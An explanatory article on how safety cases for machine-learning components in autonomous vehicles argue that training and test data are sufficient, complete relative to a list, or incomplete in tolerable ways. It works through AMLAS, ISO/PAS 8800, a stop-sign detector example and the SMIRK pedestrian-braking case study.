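# Data sufficiency, relative completeness and confidence arguments in machine learning safety cases

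## Why safety cases claim less than complete data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one. Some systems now contain a machine-learning component, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The safety case for such a system has to include a claim about the examples. Nobody can show that a dataset contains everything the component will meet in use, so engineers make weaker claims, which sound alike but have quite different meanings: that the data is sufficient for certain requirements, complete relative to a list, or incomplete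 in ways they can tolerate.

The matter has become pressing for road vehicles because on 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, built around a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at the forum's March session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Relying less on fixed tests makes the quality of the safety argument more important.

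### How a safety case sets out its argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. The goal rests either on sub-goals below it, which together support it, or on a solution, drawn as a circle, which refers to an item of evidence such as a test report. A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals holds the strategy, a short description of how the sub-goals support the goal.

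Other shapes are attached at the side by InContextOf arrows. A context fixes the scope of a claim or points to a document the reader needs. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. SupportedBy arrows show the line of argument, and no chain of them may lead from a goal back to itself.

In one of SCSC's small examples, the strategy is to argue that the team has eliminated all hazards, and attached to it is the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". The team can support the strategy with a fault tree for each hazard it found, but this evidence covers only those hazards. Extending the argument to every credible hazard depends on the assumption, which by definition has no supporting argument or evidence. Claims about data often have the same structure, with driving conditions in place of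 hazards. SCSC also acknowledges that a diagram in the notation documents what somebody asserts and does not establish that it is true.

### Why data takes over part of the specification

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The detector draws a labelled box around each object in a frame, and a separate decision component uses these boxes to control the car. The car may enter a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign, or may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind if the detector reports a sign that is not there.

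To set a requirement for the detector, the safety engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they would accept, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then account for how many stop signs the car will pass, how many frames the camera delivers for each sign and how far away the car must begin to slow down. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.

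That sentence is precise about the result and leaves out how anyone gets from pixels to "stop sign". In ordinary software a programmer would need that part too, as a detailed specification, and a reviewer could hold the code against it. Here nobody can write it. A single high-definition frame consists of over six million numbers, and no engineer has a rule that sorts all such frames correctly. What the team has is a training set of *n* pairs,

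(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ),

where each *x* is an image and each *y* is the label it ought to get. The team assumes that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y = f(x)*, and learning means finding a function *h* that approximates *f*. The rule *f* appears in no document. All that anyone has of it is its value at *n* points, and between those points *h* has to guess.

So the examples serve as part of the specification, although the 95% and the 80 metres are still in writing. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd treat the selected datasets as an implicit specification, which can be insufficient just as a written one can. Rare events cause trouble in this implicit part. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues observe that people like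 machine learning partly because it lets them leave requirements vague, and that this vagueness is a serious problem for rare events such as safety incidents. A team is also likely to have the fewest examples of these events.

AMLAS, the York method that both of these York publications describe, divides the data into three sets, and its vocabulary differs a little from that of machine-learning researchers:

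- Development data is what the developers use to create the model. It includes both the training set and what researchers usually call the validation set.
- Internal test data is what the developers use to check candidate models. They may not use it to create them.
- Verification data comes out only when the development team considers a model fit for release. People independent of the developers collect and manage it.

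Verification data is kept secret from developers because a developer who knows which images a model fails on can add them to the training set and obtain a model that handles those images without fixing the wider class of failure. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model. The resulting set will contain disproportionately many hard cases, and Paterson and colleagues accept that it need not be balanced or complete. Readers of a safety case should therefore check which dataset the word "complete" describes.

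### How a gap in the data can lead to danger

A car can behave dangerously even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of danger, while a companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and software.

The central term is functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) divides into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor whose range is too short.

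An insufficiency can remain in a system for years without causing harm, because it takes a triggering condition to expose it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing either to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition. The stop-sign detector's insufficiency might be that it recognises signs poorly through rain, though the car would still stop correctly on a dry day. The triggering condition would then be a downpour on the approach to a junction.

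Burton and Herd apply the idea of triggering conditions to learned models. They suggest that a known triggering condition is an input that people know will expose a weakness in the model, and an unknown one is an input that the training and test sets did not take into account, perhaps because somebody thought a feature irrelevant or because the world has since changed. Gaps in data therefore matter for safety. A gap may contain no triggering condition, since the model may generalise well across it, but the team has no test results from inside the gap to confirm this.

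The operational design domain (ODD) limits how much the data has to cover. ISO defines it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, and adds that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, weather or the vehicle itself. If the ODD excludes snow, a lack of snowy images is not a gap, provided the car stays off snowy roads. But people also write the ODD, so it too may be incomplete, and Paterson and colleagues say that how to assure its completeness is still being researched.

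Even a well-defined ODD allows unlimited inputs, and Paterson and colleagues say that nobody can provide a complete set of them for a detector that works in the open world. Continuous variables show why, since the angle of the sun alone has infinitely many values. A team can divide such a variable into steps, and Hawkins and colleagues then ask for an argument about the steps chosen. The stop-sign example uses glare angles of 0, 30 and 60, and the team could not collect data for every angle in between, such as 17.

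### The three claims that replace completeness

The claim that the data is sufficient for requirements R is an existence claim, meaning that the team can develop at least one model from the data that satisfies R. For example, a stop-sign team might write, "These images are good enough to develop a detector that finds stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres." Hawkins and colleagues deliberately choose this modest wording, and build an argument pattern around it, because data can make such a model possible but cannot by itself guarantee that a model will meet its requirements.

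The claim is false if no model that the team could develop from the data satisfies R, for instance because the labellers drew so many boxes in the wrong place that no model trained on them can locate a sign. A single model that fails R does not refute the claim, since the fault may lie in the training. The team can prove the claim by developing one model that satisfies R, though it needs other data to know that the model does so. A mistake in R does not affect the claim. If the 80 metres in R is too short a distance on a wet downhill road, the car can fail to stop at the sign even when the data is sufficient for R.

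A dataset is complete relative to a list L if it holds at least the required number of samples for every item on the list. For the detector, the claim might be "The images include stop signs at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage." An item can also be a combination of levels, and Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable combination. In their example, the dataset is incomplete because it has too few samples in heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images.

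This claim is attractive because people can check it by counting. But it can be true even when the list omits a condition that matters. Falling snow is not on the stop-sign list, so a dataset with no images of it could pass. If the car will drive in snow, the claim doesn't help show that the data is sufficient for those conditions.

The remaining claim is that the data is incomplete in ways G, which we argue are tolerable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes, and the team distinguishes 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of, say, a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues do not expect most practical systems to have data for every combination. They ask the team to show which areas are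 empty and why that is not a problem for the model. In the stop-sign example, the claim could be, "We have no images of half-hidden stop signs in dense fog, which is tolerable because the car does not operate in dense fog."

Logically, the claim combines two statements, that the data lacks every item in G and that the remaining risk is tolerable for each item. A single intolerable gap makes it false. For example, the sentence above is false if fog can come down mid-journey and the car keeps driving. The claim also needs G to contain every gap that matters, a condition that is easy to leave unstated. Otherwise, a team could declare one trivial gap, defend it well and have a true claim. To meet this condition, the team again needs a complete list, this time of what its data lacks. Safety engineers call a known gap that leaves a claim uncertain an "assurance deficit", and they write separate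 arguments for accepting one.

The claims also depend on each other. In the stop-sign case, the team writes the list of conditions into the detector's requirements and then reuses it as the list the data must cover. If the team also finds its gaps by comparing the data with that list, a condition that nobody thought of will be missing from R, L and G.

### What the claims have to do with harm

ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Burton and Herd state what it would take to call a learned component acceptably safe, and in words their condition is

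Pr(the output meets its safety guarantee, given that the input satisfies the stated assumptions) ≥ the acceptance criterion,

where the probability depends on how often each input occurs in the ODD. The acceptance criterion comes from the level of risk that people are prepared to accept, such as a rate of accidents. Burton and Herd concede that nobody can characterise the distribution of inputs perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

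The data claims differ in how close they come to this condition. Sufficiency for R concerns a model that could exist, whereas the condition concerns the model in the car. Relative completeness concerns how many samples a team has for each item, and a hundred images of heavy rain are not evidence of how often cars drive in heavy rain or how badly the detector performs there. The claim about tolerable gaps comes closest, because arguing that a gap is tolerable requires some idea of how often the missing situation occurs and what happens when it does.

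A wrong output does not always cause an injury. The decision component sees many frames of the same sign and may recover from a few misses, and a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction hurts nobody. So even if a claim is true, we still have to ask how much it reduces the chance of injury and what else we would need to know to work that out.

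## Sufficiency for stated requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages. A team first identifies which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, then translates them into requirements on the model. In the third stage, data management, the team argues that its data is sufficient for those requirements. Training, verification and deployment follow, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if any stage gives a bad result.

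The AMLAS guidance dates from 4 February 2021, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). In August 2026, the web page of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still had the same six stages and no sign of a new edition. The 2025 journal paper by Paterson and colleagues comes closest to a revision. It has four deployment activities instead of three, but keeps the same data argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully covering systems that keep learning in use. In March 2026, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving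 systems* (2026) still listed AMLAS among the more recent assurance methods.

### The documents behind the claim

The team starts the data stage by deriving data requirements from the requirements on the model. Hawkins and colleagues want these to cover four properties:

- Relevance is how closely the data matches the conditions and equipment the component will work with. A team might require images from roughly the position of the car's own camera, which rules out aerial photographs.
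- Completeness is how far the data covers the dimensions of variation on the team's list. For a model that predicts survival in liver failure, the team might need patients across a stated range of bilirubin, a substance that doctors measure in the blood.
- Accuracy is how faithfully the samples and their labels represent the truth. If a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van, for example, the labellers need a rule for where to mark his position.
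- Balance is how the samples are distributed among classes or other features. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients, although hospitals would also use it for women.

In a justification report, the team explains why a dataset that meets these requirements would be good enough to develop a safe model. The report usually draws on expert review and statistical analysis. The team also keeps a data generation log of its decisions about collecting, processing and adding to the data. For instance, if a patient's record lacks a blood pressure reading, the team might estimate it from the patient's age, and would log that decision and the reason for it.

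Finally, the team checks the datasets against the requirements and records the validation results. It must justify any shortfall. Some shortfalls are unavoidable. For example, nobody can reasonably stage a young child crossing in front of a fast car.

Good validation results mean little if the requirements are weak. If a team requires only that its data include some rain, three photographs taken in the rain would meet the requirement. The justification report is therefore more important for a reviewer to read than the validation results, and harder to write.

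### The argument claim by claim

The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. It applies to the development data, the internal test data and the verification data. Two claims support it:

- G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements.
- G3.3: the data meets the data requirements.

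G3.3 then splits into G3.4 (relevance), G3.5 (completeness), G3.6 (accuracy) and G3.7 (balance), each with validation results as its evidence. The evidence for G3.2 is the justification report. In the journal paper's diagram, G3.2 and G3.3 are labelled G2.2 and G2.3, presumably by mistake, since those labels already belong to claims in the previous stage.

To test the inference, we can write M(D) for all the models that a team could develop from a dataset D, and R for the safety requirements on the model. The argument for the development data then runs:

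1. For every dataset D that meets the data requirements, M(D) contains a model that satisfies R. (G3.2)
2. The team's dataset D₀ meets the data requirements. (G3.3)
3. Therefore, M(D₀) contains a model that satisfies R.

This is valid, but G3.2 is a very strong claim when we read it this way. It covers every dataset that would pass the checks, including ones the team never collected, so a single dataset that passes but is useless for training would refute it. A more charitable reading limits G3.2 to datasets that a sensible team would collect. The data generation log then matters because it shows whether the team was sensible. Hawkins and colleagues ask for the log partly because many different datasets could meet the same requirements.

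On either reading, the evidence for G3.2 is mostly expert judgement. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective. This is a serious problem because the justification report has to contain that justification.

### From missed signs to a score of 0.90

The stop-sign detector has three safety requirements. SR1 requires it to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. SR2 requires the probability of reporting a nonexistent stop sign on the planned route to be below 1% in each frame. SR3 requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

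Developers usually measure object detectors differently, so Paterson and colleagues translate these requirements into a score called mean average precision. A detector attaches a confidence value to each box it draws, and the developers choose a threshold below which they ignore boxes. At any given threshold,

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes reported,

recall = signs found ÷ all signs present.

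A box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box well enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*,

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

and the mean is over classes of object. The model requirement MLR1 is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 extends it over every level of rain, fog and the other conditions on the team's list.

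A detector can meet MLR1 and still violate SR1. Suppose it never reports a false sign but misses 8% of real signs, however low the threshold. Its average precision is 0.92, which meets MLR1, but SR1 allows it to miss at most 5% of signs.

The position requirement has a similar problem. Suppose the car judges distance by how large a sign looks, and the detector draws a box 5% too wide and 5% too tall around a sign 80 metres away. The overlap is excellent, with an IoU of about 0.91, but the car will place the sign nearly 4 metres too close.

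Paterson and colleagues ask the team to justify the 0.90 by showing that a model which reaches it satisfies all three safety requirements. For SR3, the team needs to show that any box which breaks the 1.2-metre limit has too little overlap, since otherwise a misplaced sign can count as a correct detection. The paper instead suggests using distances in the development images to show the converse, that a box with too little overlap also breaks the limit. Testing SR1, SR2 and SR3 directly would be safer, and Paterson and colleagues return to all three when they test the detector on the car's hardware.

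The translation matters to the data argument because MLR1 and MLR2 are its requirements R. Even a perfect data argument would show only that the team could develop a model that scores 0.90, and that model might be the one that misses 8% of stop signs.

### How the example meets its data requirements

Paterson and colleagues give five data requirements and briefly describe how a team might meet each. The example is invented, but they offer it as something a team could write in a safety case.

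| Data requirement | Property | How the team meets it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: only road signs found on UK roads | Relevance | Takes images from Germany, then removes irrelevant signs |
| DR3: boxes that contain the whole stop sign, even if something obscures it | Accuracy | Trains the labellers and checks a random sample |
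| DR4: an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code | Balance | Merges rare wildlife signs into one class and uses fewer of the plentiful speed signs |
| DR5: samples for each viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

A reviewer might worry most about the German images, because removing foreign signs leaves the rest of the German street in place. Cars in Germany drive on the right, so signs mostly stand to the right of the road, whereas in Britain they mostly stand to the left. The data can therefore satisfy DR2 and still show stop signs in the wrong surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues are stricter in the original guidance, which says that the data for a pedestrian detector for European roads should include images with the kinds of road furniture found in the countries where it will operate.

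DR3 is also weaker than it looks because it sets no upper limit on the size of a box. A box around the entire frame would satisfy it. An example in the original guidance avoids this by allowing a box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits.

The answer for DR4, merging the wildlife signs into one class, changes the requirement. Suppose the team has 250 images of each of four wildlife signs and 1,000 images of every other sign. Merging the four produces a wildlife class of 1,000 images, so every class is the same size. But DR4 is about each sign in the Highway Code, and the team still has only 250 images of each wildlife sign. The data therefore still fails DR4 as written, although it meets a new requirement for equal numbers in each class on the team's rewritten list.

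The new requirement may be sensible. If the car responds to a deer sign and a wild horse sign in the same way, the detector doesn't need to tell them apart, and the stop-sign requirements hardly depend on it. The team should then amend DR4 and give this reason in the justification report, where a reviewer can challenge it. Presenting the merger as evidence that the data met the original DR4 is misleading, and a team could balance almost any dataset by merging classes. Hawkins and colleagues offer a more straightforward option for rare classes, which is to note the imbalance and justify it.

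Discarding speed-sign images at random could also interfere with DR5, because the team may lose some of its few images of heavy rain. Adding synthetic rain then improves completeness but weakens the case for relevance, because the team must show that the artificial images resemble what the car's camera would record in real rain. The shortage of heavy rain also concerns only one level of one condition, whereas DR5 requires every viable combination of conditions, such as heavy rain with low sun on a damaged sign.

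None of the five requirements sets a minimum number of images. A dataset with one image for each combination could meet them all and still be too small to train a reliable detector. If so, G3.2 is false for this example on the strict reading, and the team would need to add at least one requirement to make it true.

### What "possible to develop" leaves to verification

Even if the team fixes all of this and G3.1 is true, it can still train a bad detector, for example by stopping training too early or choosing a poor confidence threshold. Hawkins and colleagues therefore attach the data argument to the side of the main argument, as a reason for confidence in the data, and use verification to show that the model satisfies its requirements.

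The team therefore has to show sufficiency mostly through verification. It must carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on the model and show that this work was independent of development. If it relies on testing, it must also argue that the test platform resembles the real one. The journal version has a separate claim, G5.9, that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. This is different from being sufficient to develop a model, and the team needs separate evidence for it.

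For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of the listed conditions and images that combine conditions, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. They also propose using the tool DeepCert to find how much fog the model tolerates. In their illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once fog exceeds 0.5 on the tool's scale, so the team could argue that the detector is robust if fog in normal operation stays below that level. Mathematical proofs about neural networks could in principle cover untested inputs, but Paterson and colleagues say that current techniques do not scale to many of the networks used in industry.

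AMLAS doesn't require verification data to be balanced or complete because that data has to expose failures, whereas development data has to give the learning algorithm examples of each condition. Another thousand images of clean stop signs in sunshine, for example, are unlikely to expose any failures.

The published argument does not quite fit this policy. In the 2021 guidance, G3.3 requires all three datasets to meet the data requirements, including those for completeness and balance, and the verification evidence must demonstrate coverage of the listed conditions and their combinations. The 2025 paper relaxes the requirement in its text but keeps a diagram in which the completeness and balance claims apply to all three datasets. A team that follows the diagram will claim a balance that its verification data doesn't have and doesn't need. Separate data requirements for each dataset would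 solve this.

Results are also harder to interpret when the test set over-represents some conditions. Suppose a detector finds 99% of stop signs in clear weather and 80% in fog. If half the verification images are foggy, it finds 89.5% overall and appears to fail SR1. On roads where 5% of the frames are foggy, it would find about 98%. To compare the test result with SR1, the team has to report the detection rate for each condition separately and weight it by how often that condition occurs on the road.

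Incompleteness is harder to correct for. If the verification data has no images of a certain condition, the team has no test result for that condition, and showing that the development data covered it does not make up for this.

### SMIRK, a full application in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a complete system and published the code, data and safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside the York team that developed it, although that team gave them a workshop.

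SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second neural network, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The system exists only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They also limited the operational design domain to clear daylight and a single-lane road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

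The team wrote twenty data requirements, most of them adapted from earlier work on pedestrian detection. In the completeness requirements, they replaced the word "sufficient" with more specific terms, such as all distances from 10 to 100 metres and all types of pedestrian in the operational design domain. They took the types from the simulator's catalogue of figures, in which every road worker is a man and every child is a boy. Representatives of the partner organisations then inspected the data specification, and this inspection served as the justification report.

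Scripts generated the data. Each of eight human figures walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and five basic shapes such as cones and cubes crossed the road in 20 scenarios each. The team reviewed the scripts to validate relevance. Accuracy took almost no effort because the simulator tracks where every pedestrian is. The team plotted the distances, the positions in the image and the shapes of the bounding boxes to assess completeness. For balance, they made the mix of men, women and children resemble that in fatal Swedish accidents, rather than aiming for equal numbers as in DR4, and then raised the share of women for fairness.

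One completeness requirement is that the data include pedestrians ranging from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripted speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian in the data stands still. Borg and colleagues still count the requirement as met because the bounding boxes vary in shape as they would for people walking and running.

The requirement for all types of pedestrian better illustrates how the meaning of "complete" can vary. The full dataset contains all eight figures, but the team divided them among the datasets to keep the tests fair. As a result, the development data contains only two men, in casual and business clothes, and one woman, while the child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. The data is therefore complete as a whole, but the part used for training is not.

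An engineering firm that had taken no part in developing the model led the verification, using 208,884 images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
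| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice as many false positives as the requirement allows. The developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on part of the development data, but the result did not carry over to new figures and shapes. A model that meets the requirement could exist without being the one a team obtains. Borg and colleagues met the requirement by using the safety cage, which rejected every basic shape.

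They conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage on, 2.3% of sequences fail, so the component passes the test but breaks the requirement as written. One of the limits may be a typing error, and whether the component meets the requirement depends on which limit is correct.

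The safety cage also makes the component much more likely to miss the construction worker, who is the only man in the verification data. This effect is not visible in the overall results. The component misses him in 54 images with the detector alone and in 2,600 with the cage on, while the number for the woman rises only from 74 to 87. All the additional misses occur within 50 metres of the car. Every pedestrian goes through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres should show the worker. That puts his miss rate at roughly 9%, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues did a separate check for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that the component met the limits.

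The likely explanation is that the cage rejects whatever looks unlike the development data, which has no construction workers. If so, this gap in the data did affect safety, but through the cage rather than the detector, which recognised the worker almost perfectly. Once the cage rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single error could make the car ignore the worker for the rest of the encounter. In the four main test drives with the worker, however, the car braked and did not hit him.

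Those four belong to a set of 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, which the team also repeated with small random changes. In the original 25, the car braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit him. The detector had worked correctly, and better data could not have prevented the collision because the car had no room to stop.

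Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of working in a simulator. Apart from moving clouds, almost nothing in the scenes varies unless someone scripts it, so the detector encountered very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. Real roads also have bins, statues and posters of people. Borg and colleagues expect that adapting the safety case to a real car would change the data management and deployment stages most, but they leave open how a team should write data requirements for such objects when its images are synthetic.

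## Completeness relative to hazards and input space in ISO/PAS 8800

A team that follows AMLAS derives its data requirements from what the model has to do. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the car industry's own guidance. It adds another source of requirements, an analysis of what could be wrong with the data and how that could cause an accident.

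A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full International Standard needs. "Publicly available" means that anyone can buy it, and ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172 pages of ISO/PAS 8800. The free preview contains the table of contents and the introduction but none of the clauses on data or assurance, so public knowledge of those clauses comes mostly from people who have the full text. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements. Hawkins is one of the York researchers behind AMLAS and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Qualcomm, describes the clause on data in more detail.

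### Why ISO leaves the details to each project

PAS 8800 applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends the existing car standards ISO 26262, on faults, and ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance and does not need to understand the car's surroundings.

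In the introduction, ISO says that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low level of risk because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. A rule such as "use at least 10,000 images of each object" might be excessive for a parking aid that works at walking pace and far too lax for a car on a motorway. A better training method could also make the number obsolete within a year. ISO therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Each team has to choose and justify its own numbers, and a reviewer has to judge that justification without an official number to compare with.

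ISO also leaves hazard analysis out of PAS 8800, because engineers already do it for the whole vehicle under the other standards. The people responsible for the data receive the list of hazards from those engineers. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), requirements under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 reach the dataset through the safety requirements on the AI system. For example, "The car must not hit pedestrians at night" could become "The detector must find pedestrians at night from 60 metres away", and then "The data must include pedestrians at night at 60 metres". If the vehicle engineers overlook a hazard, this process produces no data requirement for it.

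ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. It dropped a plan for a new two-part specification, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for any kind of AI. ISO says that later parts will add more detailed requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. Requirements on data would presumably go into one of those later parts, so teams will have to work with the 2024 text for some time.

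### The dataset lifecycle

In clause 11, ISO sets out a lifecycle for datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a V-model, a scheme that car engineers already know from ISO 26262. The team works down one side of the V from requirements to finished product, then works up the other side, checking the product against each earlier step. For a dataset, the steps are as follows:

1. Requirements. The team maps each safety requirement on the AI system, and each aspect of the operational design domain, to requirements on the data.
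2. Design. The team decides which data to record on real roads, which to generate in a simulator and which to make by altering existing images. It also decides what information to store with each image, such as the weather.
3. Implementation. The team collects, cleans and labels the data.
4. Verification. The team checks that the dataset meets its requirements, for instance by counting the images taken at night.
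5. Validation. The team checks that the dataset serves its intended use, with the help of performance measurements in simulation and on real roads.
6. Maintenance. The team updates the dataset as the world changes, for example when electric scooters appear on the roads.

In PAS 8800, a dataset can pass verification, which checks it against the data requirements, and still fail validation. Suppose a team requires 5,000 images of pedestrians at night and collects them all in a brightly lit city centre. The dataset meets the requirement, but a detector trained on it may still miss pedestrians on country lanes. AMLAS uses the term "data validation" for the check that PAS 8800 calls verification, so a reader comparing safety cases written under the two frameworks could easily think that a team has shown more than it has.

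Safety analysis accompanies the first three steps. ISO devotes about six of the fourteen pages on the lifecycle to it, more than to any single step. As Hawkins reports, the team must identify potential insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement on the AI system. The dataset requirements must then specify countermeasures that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies. The team must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

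Besides collecting more data, developers can restrict the vehicle's use. If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who could then, for example, restrict the car to daylight until the team has enough nighttime images. The lifecycle must also let the team revise the dataset when the safety requirements change or when an insufficiency appears after deployment.

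### What "complete" refers to

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties of datasets from PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The list overlaps with the four properties in AMLAS but does not include balance. A team may add properties that matter for its application.

Independence means that information does not leak from one dataset to another. Putting one frame of a video in the training set and the next in the test set violates it, because the two images are almost identical. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two public datasets for building road maps, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the same places appear in both the training and the test data. When researchers separated the data by location, performance fell significantly. A claim of completeness is weaker without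 independence, because a test set can contain every listed condition and still consist of streets that the model has already seen.

They consider a dataset complete if it contains all required data elements, including metadata, and covers the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations of the data. They give two examples of incomplete datasets. One has only a few images of obstacles close to the car, and the other has no night-time images although the car will drive at night.

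Each part of this definition depends on a decision that somebody has made:

- The defined input space is whatever the engineers have written down. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, which describes the situations the car may meet, and a syntactic part, which describes the format of the images. Engineers develop both gradually as they learn what affects the system. A dataset that was complete on Monday can therefore be incomplete on Tuesday because somebody has added snow to the definition.
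- Safety-critical scenarios come from the analysis of the vehicle, so they include only the hazards that the analysts identified.
- Plausible perturbations are changes to the input that could really occur, such as noise or dirt on the lens. Somebody has to decide whether a spider on the lens counts.
- Required data elements are the ones the team decided to record. If the metadata has no field for street lighting, nobody can count the images from unlit roads without looking through them again.

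The list L introduced earlier consists of three smaller lists, I (input space), S (scenarios) and P (perturbations). The definition does not specify how they combine. Suppose I has 200 items, S has 50 and P has 10. Covering each item separately means covering 260 items. If the team must also show every item in I and S under every perturbation, it needs 250 unperturbed cases and 250 × 10 perturbed ones, or 2,750 in total. Either dataset fits the definition of completeness, so a safety case should state the three lists and which combinations the team covered. A harder problem is whether anyone can check that the lists themselves are good enough.

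### A worked example with pedestrians at night

One way to analyse a dataset is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed for process plants. They describe what should happen at some point in the plant, such as a flow of coolant, and then apply guide words to identify deviations, such as "no flow" or "less flow". For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what would happen next. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to datasets, and give missing data on pedestrians at night as an example of what a team could find.

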